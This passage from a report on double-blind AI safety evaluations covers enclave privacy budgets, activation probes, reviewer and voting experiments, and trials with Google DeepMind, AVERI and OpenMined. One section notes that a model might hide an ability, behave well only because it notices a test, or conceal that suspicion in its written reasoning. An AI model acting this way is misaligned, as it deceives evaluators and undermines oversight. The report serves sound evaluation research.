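When $\varepsilon$ is small, the output is almost equally likely whichever version is true, so it reveals little about any single prompt. The values of $\varepsilon$ from separate runs add up, so the parties can agree on a total, called a privacy budget, deduct each run's $\varepsilon$ from it, and stop when it is used up.

The more runs share the budget, the noisier each score has to be. This is the typical noise, in percentage points, with 1,000 prompts, a total budget of 1 and the standard method for counts:

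| Runs sharing the budget | Typical noise in each score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 points |
| 12 | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 14 points |

A score of 38% on 1,000 prompts has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, because the prompts are only a sample of what people might ask. With 12 runs, the noise raises the typical error to about 2.3 points, which most evaluators could accept. With 100 runs, the scores would be nearly useless. A slightly weaker guarantee lets the noise grow with the square root of the number of runs, which helps most when there are many runs. If somebody repeats a request, the enclave should return the stored score, because averaging scores with fresh noise would cancel the noise out.

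A privacy budget protects individual prompts, but it doesn't hide the topic of the test. It also does little to protect the weights, because they aren't a list of separate records that each have little effect on the result. The parties would need an egress limit for the weights as well as a privacy budget for the prompts.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. This works well in a contest, but in a safety test the important finding may be that a new version is worse, and the Ladder would not report it.

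The evaluator could also delay every score until the end of the year, so that nobody can use one result to design the next request. But the coin-weighing method and Dinur and Nissim's random groups both work with questions chosen in advance, so delay alone doesn't stop them. Delay helps more if the evaluator retires the prompts before releasing the scores, because the answer key is then much less useful. The drawback is that the owner waits months to learn that its model has a problem.

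Whitehill recommended judging contestants only on data that hadn't contributed to the earlier scores. An evaluator could use 500 prompts for routine runs and keep the other 500 for a final test. The owner would then gain nothing in the final test by gaming the routine scores, but with half as many prompts, the sampling error would rise from about 1.5 points to 2.2.

All of these limits depend on someone counting the runs. In Trask and colleagues' design, the parties shut the enclave down after the test, and a new enclave would have no record of earlier runs. Each party could instead count how often its own key service releases the key to its asset. Each asset should have a single count covering all evaluators, because two evaluators allowed 12 runs each could otherwise pool their results.

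### Tests that need to look inside the model

So far the evaluator has needed only the model's answers, but some of the most important safety questions may also require its internal activations. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares most outside testing to asking a machine whether it is safe. A model might hide an ability, or behave well only because it has noticed the test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to deal with this second problem, because a model may not mention in its written reasoning that it suspects a test.

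Activations take up far more space than scores. A model with 70 billion parameters might have 80 layers that each produce 8,192 numbers for every word fragment it reads. At two bytes per number, that is 1.3 megabytes per fragment. The 1,000 prompts contain roughly 400,000 fragments, so a full record would take up about 524 gigabytes, nearly four times the size of the weights file. An egress limit high enough to allow this transfer would also allow the weights to be copied out.

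The evaluator rarely needs the full record. It could run a probe, a small program that looks for a particular pattern in the activations, such as one that appears when the model classifies a prompt as a likely test. If the probe runs inside the enclave and releases one 16-bit number per prompt, 1,000 prompts produce only 16,000 bits of output.

Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, has proposed an architecture for this kind of access. Its paper, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, adds two layers to a secure enclave. One is an instrumentation interface, a standard set of measurements that an evaluator may make without seeing the weights. The other is a governed egress pipeline, which all results must pass through and which limits how much anyone could extract. The paper also describes three setups that place trust in different parties, so an owner who rejects one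 may accept another.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) proposes letting the evaluator record the model's activations and change them during a run to see how its behaviour changes. The evaluator could also trace which parts of the model handle a question, or measure how strongly each part of the input affects the answer. These methods are more useful to an honest evaluator than a fixed probe, but they also give a dishonest one more freedom to choose measurements that reveal the weights.

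Researchers who study a model's internals usually look at one result before deciding what to measure next. A mutual veto is hard to apply to this work because the owner can't review a request that nobody has thought of yet. *INTCC* (2026), a paper on interactive work inside enclaves, points out that attestation can't be used to approve a user's later actions in advance. The parties could review each step, which is slow, or approve a fixed menu of measurements with a limit on the total output.

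### What looking inside costs in speed

Pour Demain tested part of its design on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight NVIDIA H200 graphics processors. It used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies out activations as each layer runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the platform, report that the enclave's protections added 33–38% to the running time, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use of a model. In their detailed figures, the increase for GLM-5.1 is 33.4%, and the 38% seems to come from another model.

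Most of the extra cost comes from communication between the main processor and the graphics processors. The main processor normally records the long sequence of instructions for producing a word fragment and then replays it with a single command. The copying tool can't work during a replay, so the main processor has to send every instruction separately. Protected hardware makes each of these exchanges slower. McCann-Sayles and Verma separated the causes by timing the same job in different ways, apparently on the other model:

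| How the model ran | Protection off | Protection on | Added by protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed instructions, no copying | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Separate instructions, no copying | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Separate instructions, activations copied | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

The evaluator would notice a bigger slowdown than the percentages suggest. An ordinary run takes 0.445 seconds, while a protected run with activations copied takes 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long. Most of that slowdown happens even without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest sending separate instructions only for the layers under study, but nobody had built this when they wrote.

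The figure of 5–7% for ordinary use doesn't hold everywhere either. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found an overhead below 7% for most typical queries on an older generation of chips. On newer chips, Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured overheads from about 1%, with software adapted to the protected hardware, to more than 100%, with unadapted software serving few requests at a time. They generally ran each configuration only once. A paper hosted by Phala reports a loss of 13–22% for one common type of model on the newer chips. An evaluation can send many prompts at once, which should avoid the highest overheads, and a test that takes a few hours longer is still practical.

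It is less clear how much the activations would reveal. McCann-Sayles and Verma report running times but did not measure what an evaluator could work out about the weights. An owner deciding whether to approve such a test would reasonably want that measurement first. The architecture paper describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for use, but the instrumentation layer still has to be built and tested. OpenMined is more confident, and says the remaining obstacle to deep audits is now institutional design rather than physics or economics. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports broad academic agreement that secure infrastructure can support deeper access, but also a gap between the auditing systems that are possible and those that organisations have put in place.

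## How well people review and vote on shared computations

Somebody on each side has to read the code for a request and approve or reject it, whether the request would return a single percentage or a set of internal measurements. If that person misses a harmful line, the veto won't stop it. Programmers do similar work when they check each other's code before release, so experiments on code review give some idea of how often people miss problems.

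### How often reviewers find a planted flaw

When researchers hired 30 web developers to check a small application with seven known security flaws, none found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more flaws that didn't exist. A party that appoints its most suspicious reviewer will therefore probably stop more harmful requests but also delay more sound ones.

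Some flaws are much easier to spot than others. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a short change to a program that manages staff holidays. The researchers had planted one of two flaws in it. In one version, the program pasted whatever a user typed straight into a database command, which let an attacker add commands through a textbook attack called SQL injection. In the other, the program let staff buy extra days of holiday but never checked that the number of days was positive, so an employee who bought minus five days would receive money instead of paying it.

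After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what kind, and let them look again:

| Planted flaw | Reviewers | Found it at first | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| No check for negative numbers | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

About half of each group found an ordinary programming bug that the researchers had also planted, so carelessness doesn't explain the gap. People recognised SQL injection because they had seen it before.

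Flaws in a joint evaluation may well resemble the missing check. Suppose the parties have approved a class of requests that return up to 20 of the model's answers, but the code reads the number from a settings file without checking it. Someone could then change the setting to 1,000. No single line of the code looks wrong, and the attack isn't in any textbook.

More reviewers help, but security flaws still get through review in projects such as Android and Chromium OS, which require several people to approve every change.

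### Telling reviewers what to look for

Reviewers do much better if they know what they are looking for. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, planted two flaws in one piece of code and gave it to 150 people, who didn't know the aim of the experiment when they signed up. One flaw wrote private data into a log file. The other protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four sets of instructions:

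| Instructions | Found the private data in the log | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a checklist tailored to this code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Telling reviewers to look for security problems made a large difference, but the checklists added nothing significant. Even the tailored checklist, which the researchers wrote knowing which flaws the code contained, didn't reliably help.

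The log file result is more worrying for an evaluator, because a line of code that logs the evaluator's prompts would cause one of the leaks it most wants to prevent. Only one person found that flaw without being told to think about security, and that person worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this mistake. Three of the people who missed the password flaw said that finding it wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment. In a joint evaluation, each side's reviewer could easily assume that the other side had checked, or that the enclave would catch the problem.

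The owner should therefore ask its reviewer a specific question, such as whether any line could send part of the weights anywhere or write it to a file. The evaluator should ask its own reviewer the same about its prompts. This takes almost no effort and is probably the best-supported improvement either side could make.

If two reviewers each had a 46% chance of finding the logging flaw and their misses were independent, both would still miss it 29% of the time. The 70% catch rate in the earlier calculation looks realistic for a familiar flaw but optimistic for an unfamiliar one.

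The rates in a joint evaluation could be better or worse than in these experiments. The participants were volunteers who reviewed code online in return for a five-dollar donation to charity. A professional whose employer's weights are at stake would presumably spend longer reviewing, and could also run the code on mock assets and check the output. But the researchers planted ordinary mistakes without trying to disguise them, whereas someone trying to steal weights would hide the malicious code as well as they could.

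Each side could also have a language model read the code, as long as the two sides use different models and a person reads it as well.

### Whether two approvers keep each other honest

A reviewer may also notice a problem and approve the request anyway. Many organisations guard against corruption with the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to approve a decision. Laboratory experiments give only mixed support to the idea behind it, that two people are harder to bribe than one.

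Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, added the rule to a standard corruption game and found that corruption increased. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied it to the side paying the bribe. The rule made no difference when people played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. In a university seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, Horten counts a third experiment, by Frank and colleagues, among those in which corruption rose.

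The owner and the evaluator have little reason to collude over their secrets, because the owner gains nothing by approving the theft of its own weights, however friendly it is with the evaluator. These experiments are more relevant to approvals within one organisation. If the owner fears that a competitor might bribe its reviewer, it could require two employees to sign off on each request, but the experiments do not provide strong evidence that this would help.

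The two organisations could still collude on an easy test, especially if the evaluator hopes to be hired again. Repetition reduced bribes in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's game, but it could encourage collusion here if the owner can choose a different evaluator next time.

### How unanimity can change a vote

Even honest reviewers may vote against their own judgement if a decision has to be unanimous. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) made this argument about juries in *Convicting the Innocent*.

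Suppose 12 jurors each form a private impression of whether the defendant is guilty. Each impression is right 70% of the time, and the jury convicts only if all 12 vote guilty. One juror thinks the defendant is innocent. If anyone else votes to acquit, the defendant goes free however this juror votes, so her vote matters only if the other 11 all vote guilty. But if 11 people all think the defendant is guilty, the juror is probably wrong, so it makes sense for her to vote guilty too.

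Let there be $n$ jurors, each right with probability $p$, and let guilt and innocence be equally likely before the trial. If the others vote according to their impressions, the probability of guilt when she alone disagrees is

$$\frac{p^{\,n-2}}{p^{\,n-2} + (1-p)^{\,n-2}}$$

The exponent is $n-2$ because her impression cancels one of the other $n-1$. With 12 jurors and $p = 0.7$, the probability of guilt is 99.98%.

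The other jurors can reason in the same way, and then their votes no longer reveal what they think. If everybody always voted guilty, she would learn nothing from their votes and should go back to trusting her own impression. The model therefore settles on a mixture, in which jurors who think the defendant is innocent vote guilty with some probability $s$. A guilty defendant then gets each guilty vote with probability $g = p + (1-p)s$, and an innocent one with probability $h = (1-p) + ps$. If jurors consider a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, $s$ must leave a doubtful juror with no preference between the two votes:

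$$(1-p)\,g^{\,n-1} = p\,h^{\,n-1}$$

With $p = 0.7$, this gives the following results:

| Jurors | How often a doubtful juror votes guilty | Innocent defendants convicted | The same, if everyone voted according to their own impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 31% | 14% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 65% | 19% | 0.07% |
| 12 | 82% | 21% | Less than 0.0001% |

Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that a larger jury convicts more innocent people if jurors vote strategically. They also found that requiring unanimity can lead juries to convict more innocent people and acquit more guilty ones than many other rules, including a simple majority.

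A request that needs everybody's approval is like a conviction that needs every juror's vote. A reviewer with a vague worry about one line may approve because nobody else has objected. The table shows no such effect with two reviewers, because one person's doubt counts as much as the other's approval. The effect is even less likely between an owner and an evaluator, because their reviewers are looking for different harms.

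When reviewers are all looking for the same harm, one who has doubts has less reason to refuse in a larger group. With the error rates from the earlier example, a doubtful reviewer in a pair should refuse if a leak would do more than about 8 times as much damage as a delay. In a group of five whose other members vote according to what they see, a doubtful reviewer should refuse only if a leak would do more than about 220 times as much damage. An owner that has five employees sign off on each request could therefore get less caution from each of them than it expects.

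People vote this way in the laboratory. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, had groups of three or six participants decide by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. This is evidence about how individuals vote and doesn't by itself show that the groups made worse decisions.

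In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen warns against concluding from his theory that courts should abandon unanimous verdicts. His model leaves out discussion between jurors, and he points out that the voting rule wouldn't matter if they shared everything they knew. But he adds that unanimity doesn't seem to encourage discussion as well as some people had thought. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* extends the model to include communication and mistrials, in which a jury that can't agree leaves the case open for a new trial.

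Reviewers of a computation request can also discuss it, and a refusal usually leads to a revised request. A reviewer who knows that an objection will take a day's work to resolve has less reason to suppress it than one who thinks it will end the project. Discussion is less reliable between parties with opposed interests. The evaluator's explanation of a suspicious line of code may not be true, so the owner's reviewer should check it against the code.

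### Interfaces for voting on a request

*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who worked with OpenMined, describes how two institutions negotiate over a request, which the experiments don't cover. Between 2021 and 2023, the designer held interviews and workshops with NGOs, AI labs, policy advisers and academic researchers. Participants were very interested in enclaves, but the designer found that attestations and certificates did little to help institutions interpret and negotiate trust.

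The designer then developed prototypes in sessions with OpenMined's founder and its head of engineering. On a polling page, each party could see a project's purpose and conditions and vote "yay" or "nay" on any computation that affected its data. The page also had a chat and showed how the vote was leaning. In a separate workspace, the evaluator could describe the project, list what it needed in the enclave, and run code on mock data before submitting it. People who don't program had a simplified view of each request and its progress towards approval, and rules written so that they could understand them.

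Testing inside OpenMined and discussions about outside pilots suggested that computing wasn't the main source of friction. Even when the enclave worked as intended, collaborators struggled with the work of governance, were unsure how the software enforced policies, and found the security guarantees hard to interpret. This fits with the 2024 trial, in which approval took far longer than the computation.

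The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The case study is the designer's own account, doesn't give the number of interviews, and doesn't test whether the prototypes led to better decisions. Someone who designs governance interfaces is also likely to hear about governance problems. The designer writes that the ideas later informed OpenMined's pilot with the AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, and that this showed joint evaluation was on its way to being "socially viable". A test of that claim would compare how many planted flaws reviewers catch, and how many sound requests they refuse, with and without the interface.

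Until somebody runs such a test, experiments on reviewing and voting offer some guidance. The display of voting sentiment could do harm if people see it before they have made up their minds. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found that people behaved significantly differently when they voted one after another than when they voted at the same time, although in theory strategic jurors should make the same errors either way. Reviewers could avoid influencing one another by each recording a private verdict before the display and the chat open. They could then use the chat to explain suspicious lines, as long as nobody reveals a secret while explaining a refusal.

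The question on the polling page also matters. Asking for a plain "yay" or "nay" is close to just telling people to review the code, and only one in 33 people given that instruction noticed private data going into a log. The page could instead ask each party whether the computation might release that party's asset, and require a short answer before accepting the vote.

Simplified views have a different weakness. The summary a manager approves may not match the code the enclave runs. An evaluator who writes the summary can leave out a line of code that the owner would have refused. The owner's own engineer should therefore write or check the summary that the owner's manager reads, and the evaluator's engineer should do the same for the evaluator's manager.

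## Trials between AI developers and outside evaluators, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tried a joint evaluation in 2024 with OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes PySyft. Both sides used material that anyone could download, so neither risked exposing anything confidential. In 2026, Google DeepMind put a commercial model into an enclave, and two outside evaluators tested it with prompts that they kept secret from Google.

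### The 2024 rehearsal

Anthropic used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, as a stand-in for its own models. The institute used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of a confidential test. Trask and colleagues report that each organisation ran a PySyft server on a small cluster of its own machines. Each server held the organisation's asset and a mock version of it. The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud, on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100.

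The two organisations first had to connect their servers to each other and to the enclave. This meant changing firewall rules to let in traffic from the other parties, and both sides had to approve the connection. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists firewalls among several everyday problems that academic work on privacy technology has largely overlooked. Another is that organisations update their software at different times but still need to work together.

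The evaluation then went through four steps:

1. A researcher looked at the mock model and the mock dataset to learn the format of the real ones.
2. The researcher wrote the evaluation code in Python, using the mocks, and submitted it with policies on its inputs, its outputs and the conditions of the run.
3. Staff at each organisation reviewed the code and policies separately, then signed their approval without seeing the other side's asset. They could check the enclave's attestation themselves, and a shared log recorded every action in the project.
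4. PySyft sent both assets to the enclave through an encrypted channel, ran the code and returned the result to the researcher. The enclave then shut down and erased everything else.

In this trial, the assets stayed on their owners' servers until both sides had approved, so a party that refused would have kept its asset on its own server. In the 2026 procedure of Trask and colleagues, the assets are already in the enclave during the review, so a refusal protects them only if PySyft enforces it. Moving the assets after approval seems safer and adds very little time, since the transfer is the quick part of the process.

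The reviewers could read all the code, including the model's internal design. This was fine for GPT-2, whose design is public, but a commercial developer would want to hide parts of its model's design. The 2024 report left that problem for later work.

### Twenty-eight minutes on one call

The computers' part of the trial took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the 28-minute call. The participants spent the other 27 minutes working out what to run and agreeing to it. Some of them said the software showed too much technical detail. They wanted something closer to the padlock in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without showing the certificates behind it.

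Suppose the owner and the evaluator in the running example go through 40 versions of a request before they settle on the final test. At 28 minutes per version, they would meet for about 19 hours, including 47 minutes of computing time. If three people from each side attend, the meetings would take about 112 working hours in total.

That estimate depends heavily on how long a revision takes. A revised request might change only two lines, and the reviewers would already know the rest. If the first request took 28 minutes and each of the other 39 took five, the total would be under four hours. Nobody has published how long a second request takes, so it's hard to say which estimate is closer.

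A real approval would probably also take much longer than 28 minutes. The reviewers had no secrets at stake, so they had no reason to read slowly or argue. The makers of the software were partners in the trial. Everyone was on the call, so no request waited in an inbox. A single call also can't show how much the time varies between requests.

Trask and colleagues also meant to assess how long each organisation took to authorise the trial, but they report no figure. Authorisation could easily take longer than any other step, because a company's lawyers and security staff may need months to decide whether an outsider's code can run on its weights at all. The 28 minutes don't include this wait.

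### Real secrets in 2026

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested a Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, under this kind of arrangement. The model had been on general sale since July 2025, when Google described it as the fastest and cheapest in the Gemini 2.5 family.

The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. The second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts to try to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

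AVERI's prompts belonged to MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. MLCommons says the benchmark has more than 24,000 test prompts in twelve hazard categories. It keeps some prompts in reserve to rotate into use later, and AVERI used prompts from this reserve, which no model had ever processed. These covered topics such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The companies that supplied the prompts worked under strict confidentiality terms, and MLCommons didn't share the prompts widely even with the working groups that had defined the hazards.

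The reserve prompts were a sensible thing to risk in a first trial because, although they were secret and valuable, MLCommons could have replaced them if they had leaked. An evaluator whose whole test consists of 200 questions about weapons that were hard to produce might be much more reluctant to agree to a similar trial.

The organisations contributed different assets and received different results:

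| Organisation | What it contributed | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model's weights and the code that runs them | A confidential report from AVERI |
| AVERI | Staff to grade the answers | The prompts and the model's answers in full |
| MLCommons | Unused AILuminate prompts | Not published |
| Singapore's institute | Its own secret prompts | Not published |

In AVERI's trial, PySyft required approval from two parties, Google and AVERI. MLCommons also had an asset in the enclave, so a full mutual veto would have required its approval too. Trask and colleagues mention no separate approval from MLCommons, and AVERI did the encrypting and decrypting. MLCommons therefore seems to have trusted AVERI with the prompts under an ordinary agreement, while the enclave protected them from Google.

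### What AVERI did with the answers

In the general design, only overall figures leave the enclave. The trial didn't test any such limit, because AVERI's staff graded the full answers themselves. The owner of an unreleased model might refuse to give evaluators that access.

According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest that summarises AVERI's own account, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Software can't control what people write in such a report, so the secrecy of the test also depended on how carefully AVERI's staff wrote. If they had described a failure too precisely, Google could have guessed the prompt behind it.

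Nobody published a score, which is understandable in a trial of a method but leaves out the most interesting result. MLCommons has also publicly released 1,200 AILuminate prompts. If Flash-Lite behaved much more safely on these than on the unused prompts, and the two sets were equally hard, this would suggest that its training had included the public prompts or similar ones. Such a gap would show what an evaluator gains from the extra work, and finding no gap would also be useful.

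Trask and colleagues also don't report how many prompts AVERI used, how many requests the parties submitted, or how long approval took. They describe the Singapore trial only briefly and don't say who graded the answers. More detail on this second trial could have shown whether approval gets quicker once the software and paperwork exist. The trial does suggest that a second evaluator, here a government body from another country, could use the same approach with its own prompts.

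### Code that AVERI couldn't inspect

Google would have had to run Flash-Lite using only operations from public libraries to keep all its hidden code within an agreed allow-list. The team judged this too much engineering work for the project. Some of Google's proprietary code therefore remained, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". The team told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

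This is a significant gap, because the allow-list works only if it covers all the hidden code. The uninspected code belonged to Google, which wasn't supposed to see the prompts, and a model can't answer a prompt unless some code handles it in readable form. AVERI had to trust that the rest of the enclave's software blocked every route by which the prompts could leak, and that Google hadn't built one. Trask and colleagues don't say how much code remained uninspected or what it did. An evaluator would worry much less about code that speeds up matrix multiplication than about code that handles text.

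AVERI still had good reasons to accept. Even with the gap, the enclave protected the prompts better than Google's API would have, particularly against accidental logging. Google would also have risked a serious scandal by hiding a leak in software it was presenting as proof of its good faith.

The evidence doesn't support the unqualified claim by Isaac and colleagues that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". AVERI couldn't verify this for itself. A government with secret prompts about nuclear weapons shouldn't accept the same lack of verification just because AVERI did.

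Uninspected code could also have changed the model's answers. Trask and colleagues don't report comparing a sample of the trial's answers with answers from the public version of Flash-Lite. This comparison would be easy to add to the next trial of a model already on sale.

### How much of the system Google supplied

The enclave ran in Google's cloud on Confidential Space, an operating system that Google maintains for running such enclaves. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so nobody without those keys can produce an identical file. AVERI could check that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but couldn't rebuild the system to confirm that this version came from the published source.

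Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues admit that this increases how much users have to trust Google. If the same company supplies the model, the hidden code, the operating system, the machine and the verification, an evaluator has few ways to catch it cheating.

The 2024 trial was stronger in this respect, although it protected nothing of value. Microsoft hosted the enclave, and Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the attestation:

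| | 2024 trial | AVERI's 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
| Test | Five public rows | Secret prompts, number not published |
| Host of the enclave | Microsoft | Google |
| Verifier of the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Could reviewers read all the submitted code? | Yes | No |
| Recipient of the results | The researcher who proposed the test | AVERI |
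| Time to create and approve | 28 minutes 3 seconds | Not published |
| Refusals | None reported | None reported |

A natural next step would be to combine the strengths of the two trials by testing a proprietary model on a machine owned by a company with no stake in the result. That would expose the model's owner to more risk. Google's weights stayed inside Google's own cloud, so the main new danger to them was the evaluators' code, which Google's staff had to approve before it ran. No developer in either trial put valuable weights on hardware that another company controlled. A developer without its own cloud business would have to decide whether to do so.

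Both sides committed real assets in the 2026 trial, though their risks were unequal. The trial is fairly good evidence that evaluators will entrust secret prompts to a developer's enclave, but weaker evidence that developers will entrust their weights to someone else's enclave.

### Who has checked the claims

The detailed accounts of the 2026 trials come from the participants. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including the first author, Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined. Only one author is from Singapore's institute. OpenMined thanks Google for early funding of PySyft, but credits Coefficient Giving with supporting the work from early prototypes through to these trials.

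These connections aren't a reason to dismiss the paper. Its authors disclose the uninspected code, the builds that nobody else can reproduce and Google's role in attestation, all of which a marketing piece could have omitted. AVERI also looks reasonably independent. When someone asked on X whether Google DeepMind had paid for the work, Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation. According to MINT Research, AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of several companies' APIs, including Google DeepMind's.

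MINT Research read the paper and AVERI's report closely and described the same weaknesses. But finding a hidden leak requires people with access to the code and time to attack the system.

A review of a different Google system gives an idea of the effort involved. Ten consultants from NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent a total of 100 working days examining Private AI Compute, which runs AI models for phone users on protected servers. Their review excluded the underlying confidential computing platform, which an evaluator would probably worry about most. Trask and colleagues describe no comparable outside review of their whole system. Few evaluators could pay for one before every test, but several could share the cost of reviewing software they all use.

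OpenMined also claims more than the evidence supports when it writes that in every earlier AI evaluation, one side had to risk exposing its assets. An evaluator who downloads a public model and tests it on its own computer exposes nothing, and neither does the model's developer. Trask and colleagues make a narrower claim, which is easier to defend. They believe this was the first use of the technology to keep one organisation's proprietary weights and another's closed test hidden from the other party.

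They also repeat that legal agreements and code review have replaced computing as the main bottleneck. This is plausible, but the evidence they cite is the 2024 trial, and the 28 minutes on that call didn't include negotiating any legal agreement. If they had published the hours that lawyers, engineers and reviewers spent on each side, other organisations could judge whether they have the resources to do the same.

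### No trial has tested a disputed veto

A veto matters most when one side wants to use it, but in both trials everybody wanted the test to succeed, and the published accounts mention no refusals. The closest thing to a dispute was over the uninspected code, which AVERI accepted. The team disclosed an awkward problem and AVERI had the chance to object, but the episode doesn't show what Google would have done if AVERI had refused. Google might have rewritten the code or dropped the trial. If it had dropped the trial, AVERI, a young institute, would have lost its part in a world first.

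The parties could test a veto without waiting for a real dispute or putting anyone's secrets at risk. They could submit a request with only one approval, using mock assets, and confirm that nothing runs. They could also plant a line that breaks the shared ruleset, without warning the reviewers, to see whether they catch it. Repeating the second test 20 or 30 times would give a rough catch rate for people who do this work professionally, which the experiments on volunteer code reviewers can't provide.

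A trial in which every request passes also can't show whether the process after a refusal works. The reviewer may need to explain the objection without revealing a secret, the other side has to revise the code, and somebody has to decide when to give up.

### Larger models and agents

Flash-Lite ran on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, the model must have fewer than 40 billion parameters to fit, although Google doesn't publish the number and may store the weights in a smaller format. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion parameters would need two terabytes, or at least 25 H100s, for the weights alone.

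Spreading a model over many machines also creates a security problem, as the 2024 report warned. The processors constantly exchange messages, whose timing could reveal something about the model's design even if nobody can read the contents. Pour Demain ran a much larger model on eight protected processors, but its test measured speed, not how two organisations approve each other's code.

The trials also used fairly simple tests, in which the evaluator supplied prompts and graded the answers. Many of the tests that governments care about now involve agents, which are models that use software tools and may work on one task for hours. If an evaluator asked an agent to break into a practice network, for example, the whole network would have to run inside the enclave, and both sides would have much more software to review.

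An agent also writes and runs new code during the test, which neither party can approve beforehand. They would have to approve the boundaries of the practice network and rely on those to hold. Testing an agent with internet access would be harder still, because it could reveal the evaluator's secret task in a web search. Isaac and colleagues single out cybersecurity tests as a case where secrecy matters especially, so a test of this kind is probably the most important thing for a later trial to attempt.

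### What governments are planning

So far, all the parties have taken part voluntarily, but that may change for some kinds of outside checking. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028. MINT Research reports that Carly Tryens of AVERI sees a gap in rules like this, which require audits to be secure and private but give little detail on how to achieve it. The Illinois audits will check whether a company complies with the law, which needn't involve secret prompts. But if an auditor does need to test a model, the company may be reluctant to take part, and disputed vetoes would become much more likely.

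In March 2026, five months before the Gemini trials became public, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). The centre and OpenMined plan to use PySyft for evaluations in which the data, the model or the test has to stay secret, and NIST intends to use the findings in voluntary standards. The announcement contains no trial results.

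One of NIST's examples is measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity. If this uses an employer's confidential records, the employer would need its own veto to protect them, alongside those of the developer and the evaluator. Published accounts of the 2024 trial and the 2026 trials don't describe an approval by three parties.

The centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, also has a more immediate use for double-blind evaluations, which could help keep test questions secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* covers a test of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. Scale has already tested about 30 leading models on them. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that it was key to use questions the models had never seen and to hold the data back.

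## Vetoes held by contract over access and publication

Most outside evaluations rely on a signed agreement between the owner and the evaluator, carried out by people rather than by an enclave. The owner can then obstruct a test without refusing it outright, by leaving a topic out of the agreed scope, withholding a tool, supplying the model only a few days before release, or deleting a paragraph from the report.

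An owner with the right to approve a report can decide after seeing the score, so it can block a finding of 38% unsafe answers when it would have allowed 5%. In an enclave, by contrast, both sides approve the computation before either knows the score.

### Voluntary testing by government institutes

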